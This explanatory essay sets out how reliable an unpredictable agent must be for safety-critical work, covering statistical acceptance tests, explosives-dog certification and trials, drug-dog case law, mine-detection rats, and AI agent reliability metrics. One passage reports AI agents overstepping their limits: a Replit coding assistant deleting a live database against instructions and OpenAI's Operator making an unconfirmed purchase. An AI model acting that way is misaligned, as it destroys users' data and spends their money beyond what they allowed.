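# How reliable an unpredictable agent must be for safety-critical work: trained animals, human staff and AI compared

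## What reliability and an acceptance threshold mean

Much dangerous work depends on agents whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Dogs search for explosives, human operators monitor nuclear reactors, and AI systems drive taxis and read medical scans. Before such an agent starts work, somebody has to decide whether it is reliable enough, usually based on a test result such as 18 successes in 20 trials.

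Comparing an agent's score of 18 out of 20, or 90%, with the rate a job requires leaves out what counted as a success, how bad the two failures were, whether the trials resembled the job, and how easily a worse agent could have got the same score.

### Reliability, accuracy and safety

Reliability is the probability that an agent does what a task requires, under stated conditions, for a stated number of tasks or length of time. The number or length must be stated because the chance of at least one failure grows with it. If failures are independent, an agent that succeeds at 90% of single tasks has only a 35% chance of completing ten without a failure (0.9^10). At 99% per task, the chance is 90% over ten tasks and 37% over a hundred.

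Average accuracy is the share of successes across a set of tasks, and agents with the same average can behave very differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compare two agents that both score 60%. The first always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest. The second succeeds 60% of the time on every task, and nobody can predict which attempts will fail. To distinguish them, the researchers run each task several times, calculate the success rate p for each task, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 because each p is either 1 or 0, while the second scores 0.04. An employer can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but can't avoid the second agent's failures that way. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly treats the average success rate as a measure of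 capability, and reserves the word "reliability" for success on every repeated run of a task (a measure known as pass^k).

Safety is separate from reliability because it concerns the harm that follows when something goes wrong. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents, each 80% accurate. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. The second agent's errors are far more harmful, even though the two are equally accurate. An agent can also be perfectly dependable in pursuing a goal that its user never wanted. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a catastrophe that happens 1% of the time.

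### Counting the failures

Some agents work only when called on, such as a standby operator who has to shut a valve when an alarm sounds. The natural measure for them is the chance of failure per task, which engineers call the probability of failure on demand. Other agents, such as drivers and autopilots, work continuously, and the natural measure for them is failures per hour. Converting one measure into the other requires knowing how often tasks arrive. An agent that fails 1 in 100 tasks fails on average once every ten hours if it gets ten tasks an hour, and about once every two years if it gets one a week.

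Measuring a searcher's reliability takes two numbers. The hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real targets that the searcher reports. The false-alert rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly reports, or one minus what doctors call specificity. If ten of 1,000 bags contain explosives, a searcher with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alert rate of 5% finds nine of the ten bombs and raises about 50 false alarms, so its accuracy is about 95%. A searcher that never alerts would be 99% accurate, so accuracy is close to useless here. The hit rate alone isn't much better, because a searcher can reach 100% by alerting at every bag.

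### What makes an agent unpredictable

An agent is unpredictable if nobody can derive its response to a new situation in advance from a complete specification. A thermostat is predictable because anyone with its wiring diagram can work out what it will do at 14 degrees. No such diagram exists for a dog or a control-room operator. A language model is a computer program, and its developer can inspect every number in it, but nobody can tell by reading those numbers how it will respond to a new request.

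Randomness is a separate problem, though the two often go together. Developers can set a language model's "temperature", which controls random choice, to zero so that it always picks its top-ranked next word, but its answers still vary. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which describes a method for specifying and testing business agents, attributes this to the hardware and the way providers run it. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the total, and that order can change because servers group each request with whatever others have just come in. Removing this variation would make the model repeatable, but it wouldn't show how the model handles the next unfamiliar case.

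This is why testing carries so much weight for these agents. An inspector who can't check the design has to sample the behaviour.

### Reliability under instruction

Much of the work starts with an instruction, such as "stay", "close the valve" or "refund this customer". Reliability under instruction is how often an agent does what it was told, and nothing else, when someone gives the instruction once in ordinary conditions. Compliance doesn't count if the instruction had to be repeated or if the agent was in a quiet training room.

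The agent may do what the person asked, or it may fail because it misunderstood the task or wasn't able to do it. It may do something nobody asked for, either instead of the task or in addition to it. It may also refuse, rightly or wrongly.

An agent can complete its task and still do damage along the way, so unrequested acts should be counted separately from completed tasks. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the coding platform Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

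Refusals are hard to score because some of them are correct. A nurse should refuse to give a dose ten times too large, but not an ordinary dose. Obeying is also a failure when the agent should have refused. A test therefore needs both kinds of case, just as a test of bag searches needs both bags with bombs and harmless ones. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on data analysis, includes tasks where the agent should go ahead, tasks where it should divert and tasks where it should stop. One of the models tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, decided correctly on all three of its attempts in 31% of the "go" tasks and 13% of the "stop" tasks, a difference that a single pooled score would not show.

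### The acceptance test and its two errors

An acceptance threshold is the performance level or rule an agent must meet before anyone may use it. Suppose the threshold is a pass mark of 18 successes in 20 independent trials. If the agent's true success rate is s, the chance of exactly k successes is C(20, k) × s^k × (1 − s)^(20 − k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials succeed. The chance of passing is the sum of this expression for k = 18, 19 and 20. The table compares this pass mark with a stricter one and a longer test.

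| True success rate | Passes with 18 of 20 | Passes with 20 of 20 | Passes with 86 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 36% | over 99% |
| 90% | 68% | 12% | 93% |
| 80% | 21% | 1% | 8% |
| 70% | 4% | under 1% | under 1% |

If the job needs 90% reliability and 80% would be unacceptable, a 90% reliable agent fails the test about one time in three (32%), and an 80% reliable agent passes it about one time in five (21%). The vocabulary for this problem comes from factories, which faced it when they inspected goods by sample. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a sampling plan as a number of items to inspect and a maximum number of defects allowed, here 20 and 2. JMP's *OC Curves for Acceptance Sampling Options*, a guide to statistical software, lists the plan's two errors as rejecting a batch of acceptable quality (the producer's risk) and accepting a batch of unacceptable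 quality (the consumer's risk).

Changing the pass mark reduces one error only by increasing the other. Requiring 20 successes out of 20 rejects nearly all the 80% agents, but also 88% of the ones that are good enough. Only more trials reduce both errors at once, as the last column shows. In safety-critical work the consumer's risk is the one that can kill people, so there is a case for setting it very low and accepting that many good agents will be rejected. But those rejections matter when a guide dog takes years to train, or when the alternative to an imperfect agent is no agent.

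An agent's 18 successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, allows a third verdict, "Inconclusive", for such cases. In its worked example, an agent passes 45 of 50 trials against a threshold of 85%. The plausible range runs from about 79% to 96%, which includes rates below the threshold, so the verdict is "Inconclusive". By that rule, the verdict on the agent with 18 successes in 20 would also be inconclusive, and it would be sensible to keep testing.

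Retesting needs a rule too. An 80% agent allowed up to five attempts at the 20-trial test has a 68% chance of passing at least once, about the same as a 90% agent has in a single attempt. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has testers set the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. That only partly solves the problem, because the number of attempts also needs to be fixed in advance.

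### How many clean trials are enough

Where a failure could kill someone, the natural test is a long run with no failures at all. The required length is easy to derive. If an agent fails with probability p on each trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants n large enough that an agent with a failure rate of p or worse would manage this at most 5% of the time:

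(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10% takes 29 trials without a failure. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. The number of trials is roughly 3/p, where p is the failure rate, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The same rule applies to hours of operation, so testing alone is not a practical way to show that an aircraft meets the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. That would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Higher confidence requires more trials, and showing a failure rate below 1% with 99% confidence takes 459.

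Drug safety specialists use the formula in reverse and call it the rule of three. If none of n patients suffers a given side effect, the upper limit for its true rate is about 3/n. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, was planned for 1,250 patients because that number seemed feasible within two years. The researchers then used the rule to calculate that finding no liver problems would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected about 16 cases, so they added a comparison group of similar size. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a count of zero should not be read as proof of no risk, and the first question is how thoroughly anyone looked for the effect. The same question applies to an agent whose failures leave no visible trace.

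Each failure raises the number of trials needed. Showing that the failure rate is below 10% takes 46 trials if there is one failure and 61 if there are two, so the agent with 18 successes in 20 trials has had far too few. The rule can also exclude agents that meet the requirement. An agent with a true failure rate of 5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 23% chance of completing 29 trials without a failure.

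This reasoning assumes that the trials are independent and that the agent stays the same, and both assumptions are easy to break. Twenty runs of one task are weak evidence about twenty different tasks, and a dog that is unwell on the day of the test may fail several times because of it. Agents also change after testing. Operators get tired, dogs get old, and when a company replaces the model inside an AI product, the old trials no longer describe the product in use.

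Above all, the test has to resemble the work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on testing AI systems, has testers first model how often each condition of use occurs, then draw test cases at random from that model. Existing test cases often don't match it. If most of them come from daylight and good weather, the measured failure rate will mainly reflect those conditions. The paper acknowledges that gathering enough labelled cases takes a lot of time and recommends adding simulated ones, though these may not resemble the work closely enough.

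### The forms a threshold takes

The simplest threshold is a fixed number. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) proposes two for releasing AI agents: at least 90% success over 10 reruns of an ordinary test, and no failures in 50 reruns where personal data or login rights are at stake. The paper did not test these thresholds, and the formulas above suggest they are weaker than they sound. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would pass the ordinary test 38% of the time, and 50 reruns without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6%. Older industries also use fixed numbers, such as the four safety integrity levels for protective systems. Each level sets a target for how much risk the system must remove, but IET's *Advancing safety in transport through automation* notes that the values for a given level differ between applications. A fixed number is easy to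 check, but it needs a justification, which is often missing.

Another approach is to require that the new thing be no worse than what it replaces. French railway engineers call this GAMAB, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), and French law now has nearly the same rule, called GAME, which uses "equivalent" instead of "as good". When a person is being replaced, the threshold is a human benchmark, meaning the performance of the people who now do the work.

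The regulator has tried to stop builders from exploiting the word "overall". STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), from the French state's technical service for guided transport, doesn't let a builder offset a higher risk of derailment or collision with fewer accidents to single pedestrians. Nor may the builder claim credit for passengers who switch from cars to the safer tram. For driverless road transport, STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) rules out a human driver as the reference. The system used for comparison must normally be another automated one, with at least two years of service and a good record. Where no suitable system exists, the operator can use a detailed study of the risks instead.

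British safety law instead requires risks to be kept "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about securing the roof and sides of a road in a mine. *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by the British workplace safety regulator, HSE, explains that whoever creates a risk must take a measure against it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In HSE's examples, £1 million is too much to spend to spare five workers bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. A measure can be required even if it costs more than the benefit is worth, and the larger the risk, the larger the excess that can be justified. ALARP therefore sets no fixed level of reliability that an agent must reach. An agent with an excellent record can fall short if a cheap extra check would catch some of its remaining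 failures. HSE also accepts that some harm will still occur when the standard is met.

A safety case brings these together in a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A regulator or other reviewer judges it as a whole. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-testing company HORIBA MIRA, recommends safety cases for approving automated vehicles because the technology is changing too fast for a fixed list of requirements. Such a case would describe the vehicle and its operation, analyse the hazards, report the tests and show how the operator manages safety from day to day. It must also contain a safety argument, which explains why the evidence as a whole is sufficient.

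In a safety case, 18 successes out of 20 would be one piece of evidence among several. The reviewer would also want to know what the two failures were and whether anyone could step in before the agent caused damage. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be useful as an assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable on its own. The drawback of this flexibility is that, unlike with a fixed pass mark, the verdict depends on a reviewer who can be persuaded to accept a weak case.

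## Detection dogs and mine-detection rats

A detection dog searches for a smell it has learned and signals to its handler by sitting down or staring at the spot. The handler then reports an alert. The dog may miss an explosive or react to something harmless, and the handler may overlook a correct signal or report one that the dog never gave. Examiners therefore certify dog and handler as one team, and a dog with a new handler has to take the test again.

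### The standard for explosives dogs

The American Academy of Forensic Sciences Standards Board publishes a national standard for explosives-detection dog teams. *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Explosives* (2021), usually called Standard 092, requires a hit rate of at least 90% and a false-alert rate of no more than 10% over the whole test. In the test, an ordinary explosives team searches rooms, vehicles and baggage or parcels, plus at least one other setting, such as an aircraft or a row of boxes that tests whether the dog recognises each smell. The test must include six types of explosive: TNT, ammonium nitrate, black powder, double-base smokeless powder, PETN and RDX. Most samples weigh at least a quarter of a pound (113 grams). The certificate lasts up to a year, and the team must do at least 16 hours of maintenance training a month.

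The effect of the 90% pass mark depends on the number of targets, which can be as low as six. The AAFS Standards Board's *ASB Std 092, Canine Detection of Explosives* (2020) contains public comments on a draft and the drafting committee's replies. One commenter pointed out that a single miss in six gives 83%, well below the pass mark, and the committee agreed that the shortest test is "all or nothing". A team with a true hit rate of 90% would find all six targets only 53% of the time, and a team with a true hit rate of 80% only 26% of the time.

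The false-alert rate has a different problem, which is that calculating it requires a count of the non-targets. Suitcases are easy to count, but a furnished office has no obvious number of places where a dog could falsely alert. When another commenter asked how to calculate the rate for a building, the committee referred to examples in a companion standard. Examiners can count only the harmless objects they have put out, but the rate then depends partly on how many there are and how likely their smell is to draw a false alert.

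### The 2025 trial

The standard came into use before anyone had tested whether it predicts how well teams do at work. In *Explosive detection canines in the field* (2025), Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues made a first attempt to test this with 56 working teams from law enforcement, government and private companies. They held two-day trials at an office building in the US Southwest, a university in the Southeast and a prison in the West.

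Each trial combined the standard's tests with scenarios meant to resemble real searches. Dijkstra (2025) describes one of each in *Sniffer dogs tested in real-world scenarios reveal need for wider access*, a summary from the journal's publisher. In the test from the standard, a jar with 115 grams of explosive stood in a room with identical jars that held air, steak seasoning, hair conditioner or coffee grounds. In the scenario, the team searched a vehicle for another explosive and a length of fuse wrapped in plastic, among empty wrappings and wrapped Play-Doh.

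The researchers used the six explosives the standard requires, but identify them only by number for security reasons. The trial was single-blind, meaning the evaluators knew where the explosives were but the handlers didn't. After each alert, an evaluator told the handler whether it was correct.

| Site | Teams | Hit rate, standard's tests | False alerts, standard's tests | Hit rate, scenarios | False alerts, scenarios |
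|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | 20 | 41% | 6% | 45% | 7% |
| Southeast | 17 | 62% | 13% | 65% | 15% |
| West | 19 | 44% | 9% | 30% | 13% |

The false-alert rates leave out the odour recognition test.

Two teams left after one morning, and none of the other 54 reached the standard's pass mark. The best had a hit rate of 88% and a false-alert rate of 6%, seven more had hit rates above 70%, and 15 found no more than about a third of the targets. Bad luck can't explain why all 54 failed. Each team faced about 18 targets on average in the standard's tests, and a team with a true hit rate of 90% would find the required 17 of 18 about 45% of the time, so 54 such teams would almost certainly not all fail.

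Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that the standard is stricter than the tests these teams usually take, some of which have smaller search areas or no odour recognition test. They also point to training, because four of the six explosives are expensive or hard to obtain and some teams may encounter them only once or twice a year, when they certify. Handlers may have been nervous, and dogs may have been tired or hot. The researchers cite an experiment in which treadmill exercise cut dogs' accuracy on weak smells from about 87% to below 45%.

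The second-day results partly support the training explanation. In the Southwest, the hit rate for one explosive rose overnight from 28% to 74% and for another from 8% to 50%, as expected if the dogs were learning unfamiliar smells. In the West, however, the hit rate for one explosive fell from 92% to 35%. Lack of practice does not explain that drop, and the researchers did not measure fatigue, heat stress or the handlers' nerves.

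The packaging made a large difference too. In the Southwest, the parcels were taped shut, as a real parcel bomb presumably would be. On the first day there, the teams found one of the explosives in only 5% of attempts. Many handlers said they didn't normally train with closed boxes. In the Southeast, where the boxes were folded shut without tape, the figure was 70%.

The false alerts also suggest that some dogs had learned the wrong smells. The worst distractors included Sharpie pens, which trainers use to label containers, and the anti-static bags they store explosives in. A dog that practises with labelled, bagged samples can learn to find pens and bags. A commenter on the draft standard had raised this danger, arguing that deliberately placed distractors show whether a dog is following the smells left by whoever hid the sample. The committee declined to set the minimum numbers the commenter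 wanted, according to the AAFS Standards Board's 2021 replies.

### Does the test predict performance at work?

Teams that did well on the standard's tests also tended to do well in the scenarios. The eight best teams averaged 79% on the tests and 86% in the scenarios, while the 15 weakest averaged 25% and 29%. Karpinsky and colleagues conclude that the standard may predict success in real operations. Dijkstra goes further and describes the result as "validating the new standard".

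That is too strong. The scenarios took place at the same sites, on the same days and with the same kind of single-blind procedure as the tests, so anything that raised or lowered a team's score in one would probably do the same in the other. Each team also met only four or five targets on average in the scenarios, so four of the eight best teams could score 100% there with just a few finds. The trial does show that the test separates strong teams from weak ones, which is useful. But that doesn't establish that the 90% pass mark is in the right place, and because no team passed, the trial couldn't show whether teams that meet it are good enough for the work.

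### Willingness to alert

A team can raise its hit rate by alerting on weaker evidence, but it will then give more false alerts. Karpinsky and colleagues think this may explain why the Southeastern teams had both the highest hit rate and the highest false-alert rate. In their view, those teams may have alerted more readily without being any better at telling explosives from other things.

A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Without the odour recognition test, the Southwestern teams had a hit rate of 38% and a false-alert rate of 6% on the standard's tests, against 72% and 13% in the Southeast. In the usual model of such decisions, the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for targets and another, overlapping curve for everything else, and the team alerts whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. If the Southwestern teams had lowered their cut-off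 until their false-alert rate reached 13%, the model predicts that their hit rate would have been about 55%. Something else, such as better training or easier boxes in the Southeast, would have to explain the remaining gap of 17 points.

Whether a lower cut-off is worthwhile depends on how common targets are and how serious each kind of error is. Suppose one item in 1,000 contains a bomb. Raising the detection rate from 38% to 55%, while the false-alert rate rises from 6% to 13%, would add about 400 false alerts for every extra bomb found. That could still be worthwhile for a team searching bags before a flight, if a false alert causes a ten-minute delay and a miss means losing an aircraft. A talk published by the International Working Dog Breeding Association (IWDBA, 2019) lists minimising the cost of errors among its guiding principles. A fixed 10% limit on false alerts can conflict with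 that principle, because it fails a team even when the extra bombs it would find justify the extra false alerts.

### Where the 90% comes from

The 90% figure is older than Standard 092. The standard developed directly from the explosives guideline (SWGDOG, 2007) of SWGDOG, a working group on detection dogs that the FBI's forensic science programme set up in 2004. SWGDOG's general guidelines already required "at least a 90 % positive alert rate" for most kinds of detection work.

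When a commenter objected that nothing scientific supported the standard's minimum sample of a quarter of a pound, the AAFS Standards Board replied that it had reviewed the rules of several national certifying bodies and that "a value must be designated to set the standard". It promised to revise the figure if research supplied a better one. The 90% figure also appears to have been adopted from what other bodies already used. It is therefore a reasonable summary of professional custom, but nobody derived it from the number of bombs that a screening system can be allowed to miss.

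The committee has been more open about this in its work on drug dogs. The AAFS Standards Board's draft *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Illicit Drugs* (2025) acknowledges in its foreword that its training programmes "have not been validated because there are no validated training programs". The committee gathered expert opinion instead, and defends the result as a way to make teams more consistent while research catches up. Consistency is useful because it lets people compare teams, but consistent teams can still perform poorly.

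The North American Police Work Dog Association's *Certification Rules* (2021) sets a pass mark of 91.6% for explosives dogs, which looks more exact than it is. The test has four search areas with three explosives in each, and the team may make one mistake, so the pass mark is 11 out of 12. It is not a hit rate, because a false alert, running out of time, or a handler opening a closed drawer also counts as a "miss". A team that finds all twelve explosives but raises two false alerts therefore fails.

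If only missed explosives count, a team with a true hit rate of 90% would pass this test 66% of the time, and a team with a rate of 80% would pass 27% of the time. If the examiner allows an immediate retest, as NAPWDA permits, the 80% team's chance of passing at least once rises to 47%. Standard 092 instead requires a failing team to complete a documented plan to correct its weaknesses before it tries again. This rule is better because the plan gives some reason to expect a different result.

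The rules also differ on false alerts. The AAFS Standards Board's draft for drug dogs and the NAPWDA test each allow one error in total, whether a miss or a false alert. Standard 092 allows a false-alert rate of up to 10%.

### What an alert is worth

Hit rates and false-alert rates describe how a team responds in tests where the examiner knows whether a target is present. In real searches, people need to know how likely an alert is to be correct, which depends heavily on how common targets are.

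Take a team that exactly meets Standard 092, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alert rate of 10%, and let it search 1,000 items of which one contains explosives. It will on average find 0.9 of the one target and raise 99.9 false alerts among the other 999 items. The share of alerts that are correct is

0.9 / (0.9 + 99.9) = 0.9%

so fewer than one alert in 100 is right. The team is still useful. It has reduced the number of items that need a closer look from 1,000 to about 100, and an item that it passes over has only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of containing explosives. But it makes sense to follow an alert with a quick check, and much less sense to evacuate an airport each time.

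The same calculation can be done in odds for any starting proportion of targets. An alert multiplies the odds of a target by the hit rate divided by the false-alert rate, here 90/10, or nine. If one item in ten contains a target, the odds before the alert are 1 to 9, and the alert makes them even, so it is right half the time. If one in three does, an alert is right 82% of the time. An alert from a dog that checks only cars whose drivers have already aroused suspicion may therefore be much more likely to be right than one from an equally accurate dog that checks cars at random.

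### *Florida v. Harris*

American courts have had to decide how reliable a drug dog must be before its alert justifies a search. To search a car without the owner's consent, police generally need "probable cause", meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime. The leading case on dogs is *Florida v. Harris*, which the US Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2013.

In 2006 a Florida sheriff's officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck over an expired number plate. Harris seemed nervous and refused to let him search it. The officer's dog, Aldo, alerted at the driver's door handle. The officer then searched the truck and found 200 pseudoephedrine pills and other ingredients for methamphetamine, but none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect. While Harris was out on bail, the officer stopped him again. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, but the officer found nothing of interest.

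Florida's highest court ruled that the state had not proved Aldo reliable. It required a full set of evidence in every such case, including the dog's training and certification records and a record of how often its alerts in the field had led to drugs. The officer had not kept a complete record of Aldo's false alerts.

The US Supreme Court rejected this checklist. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that judges should weigh all the circumstances, as they do with other evidence for a search. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, a court can presume that its alert gives probable cause. A court can presume the same if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tests its ability. This mattered because Aldo's certificate had expired. The defendant may challenge this evidence, for example by showing that the test was too lax or that the handler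 cued the dog.

Kagan preferred controlled tests to field records because field records are incomplete. If a dog fails to alert to a car with drugs in it, the police usually don't search the car and never learn of the miss. If the dog alerts and the police find nothing, it may have smelled drugs that were there earlier, or the police may have overlooked them. Standard 092 likewise uses the term "false alert" for tests and calls an unconfirmed alert in the field a "non-productive response", because nobody in the field can tell whether the dog made an error or detected a leftover smell.

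Field records don't give a false-alert rate directly, because a dog that alerts to a leftover smell may not have made a mistake, but they still matter. A controlled test measures how often the dog alerts to drugs and to clean cars. The chance that an alert is right also depends on how many of the cars a particular officer stops contain drugs, which the test can't show. A log of alerts and search results comes closer to measuring that chance. It also records how often a search finds nothing, which matters to the driver even if the dog was responding to a leftover smell.

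The presumption also relies heavily on certificates. The Court set no minimum hit rate, and certifying bodies differ in what they require. The 2025 trial concerned explosives rather than drugs, but all its dogs were already in service, and none of the teams that stayed for at least a day met the stricter standard. A defence lawyer who takes up the Court's invitation could reasonably ask how many targets the dog's test contained and who in the room knew where they were. Under the AAFS Standards Board's draft for drug dogs, an alert may help establish probable cause but is not enough on its own to charge anyone.

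### Cues from the handler

A working dog learns to watch its handler. If the handler slows down, stares or tightens the lead near a suspicious bag, the dog may respond to that behaviour by sitting, which signals a find. This can happen without the handler or an observer noticing.

In an experiment published in 2011, Lisa Lit and colleagues showed that handlers' beliefs affect the alerts they report. They had 18 drug and explosives teams search rooms in a church and told the handlers that red paper would mark the hidden smell in some of them. The building contained no drugs or explosives, but only 21 of the 144 searches ended without an alert, and the alerts clustered at the red paper. The researchers recorded what the handlers reported, so they couldn't tell how often a dog had responded to its handler and how often the handler had reported a signal that the dog never gave. Either error gives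 a false alert to anyone relying on the team.

Traffic stops are prone to this kind of error because the handler usually has a view about the driver before the dog gets out of the car. Canine Chronicle reports that an American association of criminal defence lawyers has made this argument in court proceedings. If the dog's alert partly reflects the officer's suspicion, it adds less evidence than the odds calculation above assumes, because that calculation treats the two as independent.

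A double-blind test, in which neither the handler nor anyone else present knows where the targets are, removes the problem. Standard 092 recommends that at least one part of the certification be double-blind, but doesn't require it. Several commenters opposed even the recommendation. Some argued that for safety the examiner should always know where the explosives are. Others asked how a handler could reward the dog if nobody in the room knew whether it was right. The AAFS Standards Board answered that the examiner can watch by video or from behind a two-way mirror, and that a dog on a real search doesn't get an immediate reward either.

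Some tools now make blind practice easier. Army Technology describes a system from Britain's defence laboratory that marks the target with hidden radio tags, so the handler can train the dog without knowing where the target is.

In the 2025 trial, the evaluators in the room knew the answers, and Karpinsky and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators may have accidentally revealed them. Such hints would mostly have helped the teams, so their true hit rates may be even lower than reported.

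### Animals that search for mines

Mine clearance has a stricter goal than airport screening. The International Mine Action Standards, which the United Nations maintains, define cleared land as land with no mines left down to a specified depth. Families will farm and walk on it for decades, so one missed mine can kill someone years later.

Dogs have searched for mines for many years. The organisation APOPO also trains African giant pouched rats, which are too light to set off a mine. A rat wears a harness on a line and walks back and forth across a strip of ground. When it smells explosive, it scratches the surface. Unlike a metal detector, it ignores nails and old tins, so deminers spend less time digging up scrap.

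Under the international standards, a national mine-action authority, or a body acting for it, must accredit the animals before they work. Examiners bury mines in places the handlers don't know and test whether the animals find them. A missed mine normally means failure, and there is a limit on false alarms. These are counted per 100 square metres because a field has no fixed number of places where an animal could give one.

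The best-known field results come from Mozambique. Alan Poling and colleagues reported in 2011 that rats had searched 93,400 square metres and found 41 mines and 54 other explosive devices. People with metal detectors then found no mines that the rats had missed. The rats raised 0.33 false alarms per 100 square metres, which was within the limit for accreditation.

That rate amounts to about 308 false alarms over the whole area, against 95 explosive items, so roughly one alarm in four was correct. This is a far better ratio than in the example with one bomb in 1,000 items. Each false alarm also took little work to resolve, because it meant checking a single spot with a detector.

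The rats found all 41 known mines, but a sample that small is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to 7%. Counting the other devices as well lowers that limit to about 3%, if they are as hard to find as mines. The detectors used to check the rats' work could also have missed mines, since some contain very little metal. A mine missed by both the rats and the detectors would not appear in the figures.

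Accreditation tests have similar limits. In December 2025, 20 of 24 rats passed one in Cambodia. This shows that the test can reject animals, but the 20 that passed were not necessarily better than the four that failed. Suppose the test had seven mines, a rat had to find them all, and every rat had a true hit rate of 97%. On average, about 19 of the 24 would pass, and the rest would fail by chance. Distinguishing a rat with a 97% hit rate from one with a 99% hit rate takes hundreds of mines, more than a practical test can include.

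The test field can also be easier than the minefield. Examiners who bury mines disturb the soil and leave their own scent, whereas real mines may have lain under grass for thirty years. On a training field, the handler knows when the rat is right and rewards it with food. In a minefield, nobody knows until someone has checked the spot, and an animal that goes unrewarded may stop signalling. A test result is therefore good evidence of how an animal performs that day, but weaker evidence of how it will perform in the third week of fieldwork, unless handlers keep testing it on known mines in between.

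### Searching the same ground twice

No test can show that one animal finds practically every mine, so demining teams often send a second animal over the same ground. If each animal misses 5% of mines and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given mine is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Some misses come from the animal, such as a lapse of attention, and these are unlikely to strike twice in the same place. Others come from the mine or the ground. If a mine lies deep or dry soil traps its vapour, a second rat will probably miss it as well. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and a simple way to allow for it is to assume that a fixed share of each animal's misses has a cause that defeats both. If p is the miss rate and b is the shared part, then

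chance that both miss = b × p + ((1 − b) × p)²

With p at 5% and b at one tenth, this is 0.5% + 0.2%, or about 0.7%. A shared cause behind only a tenth of the misses makes the pair nearly three times as likely to miss a mine as they would be if all their misses were independent. Adding a third animal of the same kind lowers the figure only to 0.51%. The total can't fall below the shared 0.5%, however many animals search.

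The dog trial gives an idea of how large the shared part can be. The Southwestern teams missed 59% of targets overall in the standard's tests, so two teams whose misses were independent would both miss a typical target about 35% of the time. But 19 of the 20 teams missed the explosive in the taped parcel on the first day, so two teams chosen at random would both have missed it 90% of the time. A second dog with the same gap in its training would have added almost nothing. The same problem arises when one AI model checks the work of another with similar training.

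A second search also adds false alarms. If deminers investigate every spot that either rat marks, two rats with the Mozambique rate would produce up to 0.66 false alarms per 100 square metres. Investigating only the spots that both rats mark would avoid most of these, but it would also miss almost 10% of the mines, twice as many as a single rat. It makes sense to investigate even the spots that only one rat marks, because some unnecessary digging is better than missing a mine that may kill someone.

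It also helps if the second searcher works differently from the first. A rat needs vapour to reach the surface and a metal detector needs the mine to contain metal, so each can find some of the mines that the other tends to miss. Both still have difficulty with deeply buried mines, and neither will find a mine in a strip of ground that the team has left off its map.

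## Assistance dogs and obedience on the first request

Assistance dogs live with disabled people and do practical work for them. Guide dogs lead blind people around obstacles, hearing dogs alert deaf people to sounds, and service dogs do jobs such as opening doors. An assistance dog spends much of its day doing what one person asks, whereas a detection dog mainly has to report what it smells. Assistance Dogs International (ADI), which accredits the organisations that train assistance dogs, used to set a number for how often the dog must obey.

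### The 90% rule

ADI's former minimum standards required a guide or service dog to respond to commands from its client, the disabled person it worked for, "90% of the time on the first ask in all public and home environments". This covered basic obedience, such as sitting and coming when called, and the skilled tasks the dog had learned. The service-dog website Anything Pawsable has a copy of the standards from around 2018.

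This is a clear definition of reliability under instruction. The client gives the command, so a dog that obeys only its trainer fails. The dog has to respond in a supermarket as well as in the kitchen. Only the first request counts, which makes the standard much stricter. If two requests were allowed and the dog's responses were independent, a dog that obeys 68% of single requests would reach about 90%.

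The definition still leaves open how many commands an examiner should give, which distractions should be present, and whether the 90% applies to each command or to the average. If an examiner gave ten different commands equally often, a dog could reach 90% by always obeying nine of them and never coming when called. The rule also counts all misses equally, although ignoring "stay" beside a busy road is much worse than ignoring "sit" in a café.

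Measuring the rate properly would take a long time. Estimating a success rate near 90% to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 140 commands. Doing this separately at home, in the street and in a shop would take over 400.

Hearing dogs had to meet the 90% rule for basic obedience and also alert their handler within 15 seconds of a trained sound starting. The time limit had no percentage attached, so read literally, it allowed no late alerts. There was also no limit on false alerts, so a dog that nudged its handler every few minutes for no reason could have met the requirement for sounds.

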